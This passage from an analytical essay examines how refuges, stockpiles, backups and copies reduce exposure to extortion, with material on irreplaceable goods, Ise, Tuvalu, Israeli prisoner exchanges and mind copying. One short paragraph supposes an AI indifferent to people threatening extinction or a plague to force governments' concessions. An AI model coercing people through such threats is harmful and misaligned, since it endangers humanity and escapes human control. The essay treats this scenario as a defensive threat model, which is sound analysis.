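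All three studies are about space travel, where conditions are harsher than on an island with soil and air. Small groups have done surprisingly well on Earth. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with about 18 Polynesian men, women and children. Most of the men had killed one another within a few years, but by 1856 the island had about 190 people and had begun to run short of land.

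Pitcairn was a success only in that its community survived. Nobody knows how many people it takes to maintain modern medicine or make a ball bearing, and a community of 100 is unlikely to include a surgeon, a metallurgist and someone able to train their successors. Manuals and tools would help, but a group large enough to survive for centuries could still be far too small to rebuild an industrial society.

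### Stockpiles of food and medicine

Most stockpiles are meant only to keep people alive until normal supply returns, and they are usually measured in days of supply. The world's cereal stocks have recently amounted to about 30 per cent of a year's use, or around 110 days, but China holds a large share of them. If harvests fell by half, those stocks would fill the gap for about seven months, but a nuclear war could reduce harvests for years. Feeding people the grain that now goes to livestock would make the supply last longer, if governments could agree to share it.

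Switzerland requires companies to keep three to four months' supply of basic foods, and similar stocks of many medicines. The companies own the goods and sell the oldest first, so a four-month stock of sugar never contains any much older than four months. The goods in a sealed emergency store aren't sold, so its owner has to replace them as they expire. Expiry dates can be too cautious, though. A 2006 study of an American government testing programme found that 88 per cent of drug batches could stay in use for at least a year past their expiry date, with an average extension of more than five years.

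A stockpile is a good defence against blockade because the threatener has to keep the blockade going until supplies run out. Suppose a blockade costs $1 million a day and would win a concession worth $50 million. The ratio of gain to cost is 5 against a city with ten days of food, but about 0.4 against a city with 120 days, which is below Baumann's threshold for a worthwhile threat.

When the Soviet Union cut West Berlin's land and water routes in June 1948, the city had food for about five weeks and needed a huge airlift to stay supplied. It afterwards built up a reserve of food, fuel, medicine and other necessities to last at least 180 days, and sold ageing goods to residents as it replaced them. No blockade on that scale followed. The Western garrisons and the memory of the airlift probably did more to prevent one than the reserve did, but the reserve removed the prospect of a quick surrender.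 After German reunification, much of what remained went to the Soviet Union as aid.

### How reserves fail

Seeds die even in good storage, and those of some crops die much sooner than others. In Mongabay's *Through war, wildfire and pandemic, the world's seed vaults hold strong* (2020), the researcher Ola Westengen objects to stories that make the vault sound "like a time capsule", because gene banks have to keep growing fresh seed. NordGen warns that gene banks will have to replace the older deposits. If samples lasted 50 years on average, gene banks would need to regrow about 28,000 a year, close to ICARDA's pace at its busiest. A 100-year experiment in the vault will measure how fast the seeds of 14 crops lose their ability to germinate, and the first samples are due for testing in 2030.

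Some losses come from ordinary mistakes. A 2023 review found that 12 samples listed in the vault's database were missing from their boxes. That number is tiny, but an error in drying or sealing may stay hidden until someone opens the packet decades later.

Many reserves also depend on the outside systems they are supposed to outlast. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but it has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. Without diesel, farmers would struggle to harvest the food or move it to cities. Similarly, a bunker with ten years of food but only one water pump may be usable only until the pump fails.

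A central store can be the best target because one attack can destroy it. In September 1941 a single German air raid burned the Badayev warehouses, where Leningrad kept much of its food. By most estimates they held only a few days' supply, so their loss did not cause the famine that followed. Scientists at the city's Vavilov Institute guarded one of the world's largest seed collections throughout the siege, and several starved rather than eat the seeds.

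The Svalbard vault is a less rewarding target than it looks because it holds duplicates. Destroying it would eliminate very few varieties as long as the originals survived. If a gene bank has a 1 per cent chance of losing its collection in a given year, and the vault an independent 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of losing both that year is 1 in 100,000. But if gene banks neglect their own seeds because they trust the vault, the vault will hold the only good copy, and the yearly risk of losing the collection entirely will be 100 times higher.

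### Threats to end humanity

The effect of a human refuge on extortion depends on what the defender values. Suppose that a defender assigns 100 units of value to the people now alive and 900 to humanity's future, and that a refuge has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and rebuilding. The table uses the earlier values of *s*, *w* and *b*, and leaves out the few people inside the refuge.

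| Threat | Loss without refuge | Loss with refuge | Exposure without refuge | Exposure with refuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 1,000 | 550 | 630 | 347 |
| Kill everyone, if only living people count | 100 | 100 | 63 | 63 |
| Kill 90% of people, leaving enough to rebuild | 90 | 90 | 57 | 57 |

The refuge removes nearly half the exposure to a threat of extinction for a defender who cares greatly about the future. It does almost nothing for a defender who cares only about people alive now, or against a threat to kill most people. A refuge for 10,000 people shelters about one person in 800,000. Even if everyone in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland survived, they would be only about 0.4 per cent of humanity.

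If humanity had good refuges, an AI indifferent to people, like the one in Christiano's example, would gain less by threatening to kill everyone. But it could instead threaten a plague that would kill nine people in ten, and the refuges would give governments hardly any more reason to refuse its demands.

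## Places and objects that a copy cannot replace

A refuge protects humanity much as a seed vault protects a variety of wheat. Individuals may die, but others of the same kind carry on. This is enough for a defender who values the kind and would accept any adequate copy or successor. But a defender who values the particular original loses it when it is destroyed, however many copies remain. Most people value their friends this way, along with some objects and places.

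Most people who care about a painting, a battlefield or a sacred mountain would not exchange the original for a copy. Other goods don't depend on an original. Novels are the simplest example, since printers could soon replace every burned copy of *Middlemarch* from one surviving paperback. A seed variety can be regrown from any living sample. A language has no original, and lasts as long as enough people speak it.

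| Good | What has to survive | What a copy or record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | An accurate text | Almost nothing |
| Seed variety | Living seed with the same genes | Almost nothing |
| Language | A community of speakers | Everyday use, if only recordings remain |
| Painting | The surface the artist worked on | The artist's own hand |
| Battlefield | The ground where the fighting took place | The link with the event, and often the graves |
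| Sacred mountain | The mountain, and a way for worshippers to reach it | Its holiness |

Some people can value a work in any copy, while others value a particular original. The British Library owns George Eliot's manuscript of *Middlemarch*. A thief who threatened to burn it could put pressure on the library but little on readers, who would still have the novel.

### Cohen's defence of existing things

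The political philosopher G. A. Cohen kept one eraser throughout his academic career. He would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for another worn to the same shape and just as dirty. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) distinguished two ways of valuing something for more than the amount or type of value in it. In personal valuing, as with the eraser, someone treasures a thing because of their own connection with it. In particular valuing, someone with no such connection values a thing as the particular valuable thing that it is.

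Cohen's examples of particular valuing are deliberately impersonal. He thought that a painter who finished a picture five minutes ago already has a reason not to reuse its pigment to make a better one. He also thought that a person could believe a new building was the greatest ever, and that it was right to build it, yet still grieve for the one it replaced.

Cohen was arguing against theories, such as standard utilitarianism, on which objects matter only for the value they contain, so an equally good replacement leaves nothing to regret. He admitted that his alternative was "an expensive taste", because it gives up some value to keep things that have value. But this bias in favour of keeping them is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out.

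Cohen's bias makes a defender easier to extort. In the earlier example, an unprotected good worth 100 units had an exposure of 63. If an equally good replacement were available free, a defender who cares only about the total value would have nothing to lose, so the exposure would be zero. A defender who would give up 30 units to keep the existing good would still have an exposure of about 19.

### How history makes a thing irreplaceable

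Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, agrees with Cohen that people resist replacements but thinks Cohen explained it badly. He calls an object meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. A stolen umbrella doesn't qualify, because its owner just wants another umbrella. A unique history is not enough to make an object meaningfully irreplaceable, since everything has one, including a piece of lint that survived the Great Fire of London.

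Cohen's theory makes too many things irreplaceable. If every beautiful thing has value as the particular thing it is, beyond its beauty, then so does every flower in a field. Yet if a child steals a bunch of wild flowers, the owner can pick another that is just as good. Matthes also sees no principled reason why paintings should have this value and umbrellas should not, except that people already regard paintings as irreplaceable, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

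Matthes holds that a thing's history matters when it is part of what makes the thing valuable. He borrows an example about Jimi Hendrix's guitars. Someone who wants a guitar that Hendrix played could accept any of several, but someone who wants the one he played at Woodstock has no substitute. A thief who took the Woodstock guitar would have much more leverage over the second collector than over the first.

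Matthes then treats historical value and irreplaceability as entirely separate. He imagines a grandfather's ring splitting into two rings that share its entire past. Each could replace the other, but both would still offer what he thinks people value in old things, a real connection with a time they cannot visit. The only key to a lockbox, meanwhile, may be irreplaceable even if nobody cares about its past.

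Bradford (2024) argues in *Irreplaceable Value* that value is irreplaceable when it depends centrally on properties that nothing new can acquire, such as having been painted by Michelangelo. The word "centrally" excludes ordinary things with a unique past, such as the specks of dust that help colour a sunset, because other specks would do as well. But the dirt in the patina of an early 19th-century Shaker chair came from two centuries of household use, and modern dirt would make the patina a fake. Several objects can have irreplaceable value on the same grounds, as do the roughly 650 surviving violins by Antonio Stradivari, because no more can be made.

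Philosophers disagree about whether consequentialism, which tells people to produce the most good, can account for the value of irreplaceable things. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argued that utilitarianism cannot in principle justify preserving things that are irreplaceable because of their history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) replies that consequentialism can explain many of Cohen's cases by valuing historical significance for its own sake. On either view, an extortionist gains leverage, because both allow that a new object may fail to make up for an old one.

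### Sentiment, experience and importance

A sceptic may put the preference for originals down to sentiment. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, agrees that attachment explains the preference but thinks it still gives people a reason to keep the original. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful. But people can form new attachments. Matthes discusses Linus, who rejects every substitute for his lost security blanket and is devoted to a new one four days later. If pain were the whole loss, the loss would shrink as the owner recovered.

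The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) criticizes the special status of originals in the art market, calling the norm of authenticity on which prices depend artificial, often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction that the participants have agreed on. Even if she is right, an owner who values an original is just as exposed to extortion, because exposure depends on what the owner would give up to protect it. However, an owner who came to see this attachment as a mistake would become less exposed without building or copying anything.

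Another objection is that old objects only help people think about the past, so a good copy could prompt the same thoughts. Matthes first answers that people commonly think the value is in the objects themselves, but this is weak because the objection questions that opinion. His better answer is that thinking about a distant place is no substitute for going there, and handling an old object is the closest anyone can come to visiting the past.

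Copies can still supply much of the experience. France closed the painted cave at Lascaux to the public in 1963 because visitors were damaging it, and crowds now see replicas nearby. The replicas reduce what visitors would lose if the cave were damaged or destroyed, and they make it easier to keep people out of the original. Researchers have not settled whether people enjoy a genuine work more than a good reproduction. Many studies show people the originals in a museum and the reproductions in a laboratory, so the setting may explain any difference in enjoyment.

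People also care about what they believe they are looking at. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, recalls that *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold for a fortune in 1937 as a Vermeer and lost most of its value when it proved to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren, although the picture itself had not changed. A museum could secretly hang a perfect copy and give its visitors the same experience until they found out.

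Finally, an irreplaceable thing may not be worth much. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy *Make a Wish Cottage*, a sentimental painting by Thomas Kinkade, unless someone lives on thin gruel for life and loses 100 units of well-being a day. Nobody has to make this sacrifice. Bradford holds that irreplaceability strengthens the reasons to protect a thing but doesn't outrank every other good. If the demon held Monet's *Water Lilies* instead, she thinks the sacrifice might be worth it.

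The exposure formula has separate terms for whether a good can be restored and how large its loss would be. A family snapshot with no copy has an *r* of zero, but if its loss is only 5 units, its exposure is about 3, a quarter of the figure for the backed-up good in the earlier example.

Some defenders have gone much further than Bradford. The British writer Harold Nicolson said in 1944 that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if doing so meant his sons' deaths, because irreplaceable things mattered more than replaceable ones. A person who meant this would concede almost anything to someone able to blow up the church. Matthes finds both the trade and Nicolson's view of people as replaceable distasteful.

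### Experiments with duplicates

The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested how children aged three to six respond to copies that seem perfect. They showed the children a "copying machine", which was really a conjuror's cabinet with an accomplice behind a screen who slipped in replicas. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children did not insist on the originals of ordinary toys. But a quarter refused to let the machine copy the toy they slept with every night, and most of the others wanted the original back afterwards.

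The experiment had only 43 children, according to the journalist Jonah Lehrer's account, which Glenn quotes in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*. They chose the duplicate of an ordinary toy 62 per cent of the time, and four refused to have their special object copied. If those four were the quarter who refused in the university's account, only about 16 children faced that choice.

A second study offered six-year-olds a metal goblet and its duplicate. Children told that the goblet was special because it was silver thought the two were worth the same, while those told that it had belonged to the Queen thought the original was worth more. Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) concludes that such attachments do not depend on anything a child can see or feel in the object.

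George Newman and Bloom then looked for the reasons behind adults' preferences. In one of their five experiments, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they tended to value the paintings similarly. The other half heard that one artist had copied the other, and they gave the original an especially high value and the copy an especially low one. Both groups judged the same pictures, so the difference in their estimates came from what they had been told about how the pictures were made.

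In another of the experiments, 256 people read about the making of a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. Jarrett reports that they valued the sculpture much more when the artist had worked on it by hand than when machinery had done the work, but that this made far less difference for furniture. Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) attributes the special value of originals to the creative act and physical contact with the artist.

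*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) measured the preference for originals among 241 adults in the United States and India. Each person imagined a machine that made exact copies, then rated one object and its duplicate on price, how much they would like to own it and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three ratings. Americans gave a famous artist's painting 76 out of 100 and its duplicate 39. The table divides each duplicate's score by the original's.

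| Object | Duplicate's value relative to the original, US | The same, India |
|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 51% | 82% |
| Sweater owned by John F. Kennedy | 36% | 82% |
| Dinosaur bone | 53% | 62% |
| Moon rock | 61% | 58% |

The Indian respondents discounted copies of the bone and the rock about as heavily as the Americans did. The two groups differed over objects linked to a person, which Gjersoe and colleagues attribute to Americans' greater emphasis on individuals. A follow-up with 609 people replaced Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity. The pattern was similar, but this time the Indian respondents clearly preferred the original sweater too.

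If these ratios applied after a loss, a perfect copy of the painting would reduce an American owner's exposure by about half. It is far from certain that they would, because the participants were judging imaginary objects that they did not own, and the original still existed beside the copy. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study of 37 students in which the original no longer existed. The students were less willing to accept a duplicate as a continuation of a lost artwork than of a lost tool, but more willing if the artist had made the duplicate himself.

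### Ise and the Nara Document

At Ise, Japan's most revered Shinto shrine, carpenters rebuild the main buildings about every twenty years on an empty plot beside the old ones. The custom began in the late 7th century and lapsed for more than a hundred years during civil wars. The 62nd rebuilding finished in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. Each rebuilding takes about eight years and some 10,000 cypress trees. Craftsmen also remake the shrine's treasures, and much of the old timber goes to other shrines.

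Carpenters rebuild the shrine at Ise every twenty years, so its wood is never very old, but worshippers regard it as the same shrine that stood there 1,300 years ago. An arsonist would have less leverage there than at most ancient buildings, because the carpenters know how to replace the shrine and would have done so within twenty years anyway. But a copy could not replace the site or the sacred mirror that embodies the sun goddess. The site stays the same apart from the move between neighbouring plots, and the priests carry the mirror from the old building to the new one rather than remake it.

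Ise is unusual even in Japan. At Horyu-ji, a temple near Nara with some of the oldest wooden buildings in the world, restorers keep as much of the ancient timber as they can.

Forty-five specialists from 28 countries met in Nara in November 1994 to reconsider how to judge authenticity. The World Heritage rules at the time based this judgement on design, materials, workmanship and setting, which suited stone monuments better than wooden buildings whose parts need regular replacement. The resulting Nara Document on Authenticity holds that such judgements can differ between cultures, and within one culture, so they cannot be based on fixed criteria. It allows evidence from use and function, traditions and techniques, and spirit and feeling, as well as from materials.

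The same copy can therefore give a different *r* in different cultures, and a government can't raise *r* by decree. Ise's worshippers accept the new shrine because rebuilding it is part of their religion. A replica of Notre-Dame would not gain the same standing just because the French state said so.

### Why places are harder

The librarians of Timbuktu could send manuscripts away by car, but a valley cannot be moved. A place also includes its surroundings, the people buried there, the people who live nearby and what people do there. Matthes writes of standing at Gettysburg where Pickett's Charge, a disastrous Confederate assault, took place in 1863. Engineers could shape a field elsewhere to the same contours, but it would not be the place where the soldiers died.

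Egypt tried moving both monuments and people when the Aswan High Dam flooded Nubia in the 1960s. Engineers cut the temples of Abu Simbel into blocks and rebuilt them about 65 metres higher, where tourists still visit them. The state also moved about 50,000 Nubians to new villages near Kom Ombo, many of them named after the old ones. The new villages were away from the river the Nubians had lived beside, and the reservoir covered their old homes and their ancestors' graves. Half a century later Nubians were still campaigning to go back, and Egypt's 2014 constitution promised to return them to their original areas.

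Many places are at least hard to destroy. An ordinary attacker can't demolish a mountain, though a mining company can do it slowly. Seizing a sacred place or shutting out its worshippers is much easier, and can work better for extortion than destroying it. An occupier can reopen the site in exchange for a concession, which makes *b* low, and close it again to make another demand.

Open threats against heritage sites are rare. In January 2020 Donald Trump warned that if Iran retaliated for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, the United States would strike 52 Iranian sites, some of them important to Iranian culture. The threat drew wide condemnation because such attacks can be war crimes, and Trump soon said he would obey the law. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and the United States did not bomb the sites. The missiles killed no Americans, so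 it is hard to tell how much the threat restrained Iran.

### Tuvalu's digital copy

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 11,000 people on low coral islands, is making the most ambitious attempt to copy a place. Its foreign minister, Simon Kofe, announced in November 2022 that rising seas had left the country no choice but to become the world's first digital nation, starting with a digital model of the islet of Te Afualiku. A year later the government reported that it had scanned all 124 of Tuvalu's islands and islets. It also plans to store cultural records and run government services online, so that the state could keep working if its people had to scatter.

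Tuvalu's project is a good test of how much of a country a copy could save, although nobody is extorting Tuvalu. Records, songs and maps copy well. Statehood may also survive, though that depends more on law than on scans. Tuvalu amended its constitution in 2023 to declare that the state would continue even if it lost its land. Australia has accepted this in a treaty, and the International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost one of its constituent elements. Continued recognition would help Tuvalu keep its rights over a vast area of ocean, where foreign fishing fleets pay for licences.

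The model does little for someone who wants to live on Funafuti, fish in its lagoon and be buried beside their parents. Suppose an islander assigns 60 units of value to the islands as a home, 20 to the records and culture that an archive could hold, and 20 to the state and its rights. If the digital nation preserved 10 per cent of the first, 80 per cent of the second and half of the third, *r* would be 0.32, and a threat to drown the islands would keep about two-thirds of its force. A foreign historian interested mainly in the records might put *r* at 0.8.

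Tuvalu has reclaimed about seven hectares of raised land in Funafuti to protect the place itself rather than rely on a digital copy. A treaty with Australia also lets up to 280 Tuvaluans move there each year. When the first ballot opened in 2025, the number of people included in applications equalled about four-fifths of Tuvalu's population. Emigration protects lives, but it may leave fewer people to maintain the islands as a home.

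### Questions for sorting goods

The answers to these questions give a rough idea of how much copying would weaken a threat. Each group that might have to make a concession should answer them, because a threatener can target whichever group is least willing to accept a copy.

1. If the original disappeared tonight, would an exact copy do? For a novel or a seed variety it would, so *r* can come close to 1 and a cheap backup may remove most of the exposure.
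2. Does anything else in existence have value in the same way? A museum that would accept any of Hendrix's guitars already has a partial backup, provided the others are for sale.
3. Does restoring the good depend on people with particular skills? If so, as at Ise, a threat to those people is also a threat to the backup.
4. How much of the value comes from the location, the graves, the rituals and the neighbours? No scan restores that part, so it needs protection where it is.
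5. What would the group give up to save the part that no copy can restore? If the answer is very little, as with Kinkade's cottage, the good can be irreplaceable and still be useless to an extortionist.

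## Why living people remain exposed

If a plague killed a tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, births would restore the population in roughly 13 years at the present rate of growth. That would make up the loss for anyone who valued humanity only as a kind, but not for the families of the dead. In the exposure formula, *r* is zero for a person who has died.

### The argument that people are not interchangeable

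No experiment could settle whether people should be valued as particular individuals, so the case has to be argued. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone can reasonably accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When one person suffers so that another can gain, the gain does not compensate the one who suffered. For the same reason, a newborn child does not make up for a dead neighbour, however well the child's life goes.

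John Taurek went further in a 1977 article, *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of survival. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* recounts that he asked those who think five deaths are worse than one, "worse for whom?" No single person would lose five lives. He agreed that five valuable objects are worth more than one, but denied that people matter in the way objects do, and wrote that as mere objects they would be nearly as common as toadstools.

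Taurek's view would make dispersal almost useless against threats to human life. In the exposure model, spreading a good over ten sites cut the loss from an attack on one site from 100 units to 10, but this assumes that losses add up. A defender who agreed with Taurek would have as much reason to concede to a threat against one village as to a threat against ten.

Most ethicists think the number of people who can be saved matters. Pomona College's *Yes Numbers Count* (2019) describes Jonathan Glover's objection to an argument by Elizabeth Anscombe that resembles Taurek's. Taurek accepts that a rescuer must save one person stranded on a rock as the tide comes in. But if one person is on one rock and two are on another, he gives each rock an equal chance of rescue, as if the extra person made no difference.

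*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose Ann is stranded on one rock, and Bob and Carl are stranded on another. If saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob alone and exactly as good as saving both men, then saving Bob alone should be as good as saving both. Yet it would plainly be wrong to take Bob and leave Carl behind when the rescue boat has room for both.

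In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that people who save the larger group do give everyone equal weight, since more people count for more if each counts for one. He also examined Taurek's example of a man, Y, who could save a stranger's life only by losing his own arm. Taurek thought that if Y may keep his arm, an outsider cannot be obliged to save the stranger's life rather than Y's arm. The obvious reply is that Y would suffer the loss himself and the outsider would not. Similarly, in a hostage case, the captive's mother may put her son before everyone else, but it doesn't follow that a minister may ignore the people whom a released prisoner might kill.

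Some critics partly agree with Taurek. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts a coin toss between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, because giving everyone a fair chance may then matter more than saving one extra life, but it does not accept one in every case where the groups differ in size. The critics have the better case, but it concerns only *L*, the size of the loss. They can hold that ten deaths are ten times as bad as one and still agree that none of the dead can be brought back.

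### Prisoner exchanges for Israeli captives

Israel is well defended, yet it has conceded a great deal to recover a few captives. On 25 June 2006 Palestinian militants tunnelled under the Gaza border, attacked a tank and captured a soldier, Gilad Shalit. The Israeli military's *Gilad Shalit Exchange* (2017) confirms that Israel released 1,027 prisoners for him on terms agreed in October 2011.

According to Schweitzer (2012) in *A Mixed Blessing*, Israel had little choice but to bargain for Shalit because it never found out where Hamas was holding him and so could not rescue him. In 2009 it released 20 female prisoners for a video of him. It later exchanged 1,027 prisoners for Shalit himself, including 303 serving life sentences. The first 477 released had been responsible for attacks that killed 569 Israelis.

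Hamas won somewhat less than the total suggests. Israel alone chose the other 550 prisoners. Most of them had short sentences or were close to release, and none belonged to Hamas. Hamas also dropped its demand for at least 50 of the 125 most important prisoners on its list and let Israel send 206 prisoners to Gaza or abroad instead of home. Even so, Israel had crossed what its leaders had called red lines.

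Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages on 7 October 2023, about one for every 40,000 people in Israel. The table compares the exchanges that followed with earlier ones.

| Exchange | Captives returned | Palestinians released | Released per captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 | 1,150 | 383 |
| October–December 2011 | 1 | 1,027 | 1,027 |
| November 2023 | 105 | About 240 | 2 |
| January–February 2025 | 33, including 8 dead | 1,778 | 54 |
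| 13 October 2025 | 20 living | 1,968 | 98 |

The 2023 figures come from Michigan Public's *'No greater commandment'* (2025). For early 2025, Jones (2025) puts the planned releases at 1,900 in *Final swap of Gaza truce deal sees return of 4 dead hostages*, but Benson (2025) reports in *1,778 Imprisoned Palestinian Terrorists Released as Ceasefire’s First Stage Ends* that Israel had released 1,778 by the end of the ceasefire's first stage. The October figure comes from *Israel and the occupied territories*, a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which interviewed all the detainees before their release.

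The January 2025 agreement specified how many prisoners Israel would free for each kind of hostage. Israel was to free 30 for a civilian and 50 for a female soldier, according to DW's *How will Israel-Hamas ceasefire, hostage release work?* (2025). The Times of Israel's *Text of the hostage-ceasefire agreement reached between Israel and Hamas* (2025) shows that the 30 prisoners for each man over 50 had to include three with life sentences. Israel was to free 110 prisoners with life sentences for nine ill and wounded hostages. For two men whom Hamas had held for about a decade, Israel agreed to free 30 prisoners each, plus 47 whom it had released in exchange for Shalit and later rearrested.

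CP24's *Israel returns Palestinian bodies, official says, marking last exchange* (2026) reports that Israel returned 15 Palestinian bodies for each hostage's remains under the October agreement. Hamas could extract concessions even for dead hostages, whom it could no longer harm, because their families wanted to bury those particular remains.

Israel recovered few living hostages by force. A tally published by myMotherLode in late 2025 lists eight whom Israel rescued alive and 160 who came home through exchanges or other deals. The ICRC's final statement, in January 2026, reports 195 hostages returned since October 2023, 35 of them dead, which also leaves 160 living. Shelters and interceptors had protected millions of Israelis from rockets, but they could not protect people already held in tunnels in Gaza.

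The ratios in the table don't measure how many Palestinian lives Israel considers equal to one of its own. Gershon Baskin, a peace activist who helped arrange the Shalit exchange, told Michigan Public that Israel would love to trade one for one. But Palestinians have long wanted as many of their prisoners home as possible, and Israel held nearly 10,000, many without charge. Of the prisoners freed in October 2025, 250 were serving life sentences and 1,718 were Gazans arrested during the war, according to *Hamas handed over all 20 living Israeli hostages* in Hürriyet Daily News. Both sides were bargaining over particular people whose families wanted them back.

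Hamas's leverage from the hostages also had limits. Israel fought in Gaza for most of two years while Hamas held them, despite large protests by their families. The agreements covered a ceasefire and troop withdrawals as well as prisoners, and American pressure helped produce them, so nobody can say how much Israel conceded for the hostages alone.

Israel's reasons for meeting captors' demands are partly religious and partly political. Israel drafts its citizens and promises to bring them back if an enemy captures them. Rabbi Donniel Hartman, who heads a research institute in Jerusalem, cited the medieval scholar Maimonides, who wrote that no commandment is greater than redeeming captives. In polls in early 2025, around 70 per cent of Israelis supported the ceasefire agreement.

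Many opponents feared that it would encourage more kidnapping. Carnegie Council's *Freeing Gilad* had made the same objection to the Shalit exchange, which freed Yahya Sinwar. Sinwar later led Hamas in Gaza, and Israel considers him a planner of the October 2023 attack. Baskin nevertheless said he had no regrets, because "Shalit was saved." He was weighing the life of a known captive against those of later victims whom nobody could have identified in 2011.

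Some right-wing lawmakers proposed executing people convicted of terrorism, which would leave fewer prisoners for kidnappers to demand. In March 2026 Israel's parliament made death the default sentence for Palestinians whom military courts convict of deadly attacks, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel passes law making death penalty default sentence for Palestinians convicted* (2026). Hartman had predicted that such a law would not stop the exchanges: "if they have somebody, we're going to pay the price." A kidnapper could also demand a stay of execution, and Israel would have fewer prisoners to trade for its own people.

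### Named and unnamed victims

This leverage may come from what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to do more for a particular person in danger than for people known only as a number. Schelling wrote in 1968 that if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers will flood the post office with small donations, but few will mind if a lack of tax revenue lets hospitals deteriorate and causes slightly more deaths.

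Experiments seemed to support him at first. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested a very weak form of identification, in which the victim had already been selected but participants learned nothing personal about them. People were still more generous than when the selection had yet to take place. In a better-known experiment from 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate up to $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14.

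Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and how much people helped, so identification accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly with a single victim, or in favourable conditions such as a photograph of a poor child. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted the same data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

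Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records the attempt as a failure. The estimated effect of identifying the victim was zero, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent of the variation. Another large replication asked 1,835 Americans to imagine donating to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people said they would give.

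The evidence on how the number of victims affects helping is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totaling 13,259 participants, found that people tended to help less as the group in need grew.

These experiments mostly measured small gifts to strangers, so they can't show that naming a captive makes no difference to a government. But they make it unlikely that the identifiable victim effect explains the exchange of 1,027 prisoners for one soldier. Israelis knew Shalit's name, but they also had a promise to keep and children of their own in the army, and his family campaigned for five years. Those reasons would remain even if the effect didn't exist.

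### Storing people for later revival

If nothing can restore a dead person, a defender might try to put living people beyond an attacker's reach. Christiano thought storing humans and reviving them later could address human fragility, but he did not welcome the idea. Such storage is conjecture, because nobody has ever frozen an adult and brought them back.

In July 2025 a boy was born in the United States from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years. Frozen embryos could help to preserve humanity if adults survived to bear and raise the children, but they don't protect people who are already alive. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2023 that they had stored rat kidneys at very low temperature for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them into rats, where they worked. Preserving a whole person is much harder, mainly because memory seems to depend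 on fine connections between brain cells that freezing could destroy.

Suppose the technology did work, and a defender stored half a population in a vault. An attack has a 0.1 chance of success inside the vault and a 0.9 chance outside, and 10 per cent of the people in the vault never wake up. If the whole population is worth 100 units, storage loses 5 units even if no attack comes. When somebody threatens everyone and the defender refuses, the vault reduces the expected loss from the attack from 72 units to about 40. The vault is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a threat is above about 15 per cent.

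That calculation leaves out most of what stored people would give up. They might live just as many years, but they would miss time with anyone who stayed awake, and parents could miss their children's childhoods. Stored people also couldn't work, vote or defend themselves, which would weaken a population in conflict with a machine. They would depend completely on the vault's guards and power supply, so a disloyal guard could hold all of them hostage. The half of the population outside the vault would be as exposed as before.

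### Whether a copy would save the person

A copy of a mind would be closer to a data backup. If someone could record everything in a brain that matters to memory and character, and run it on a computer or build it into a new body, killing the original might no longer destroy the person, but this is also conjecture. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each connection behaves.

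Even a perfect copy of a person might not save that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a scanner that records every cell in a traveller's body and sends the information to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. The usual scanner destroys the original. A newer one leaves him alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book.

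The case is a problem for anyone who thinks the replica is the same person as the traveller, because there are now two men and one of them is about to die. Parfit agreed that they were different people, but he concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and the replica has it. In his view, the dying man should therefore regard his situation as about as good as ordinary survival.

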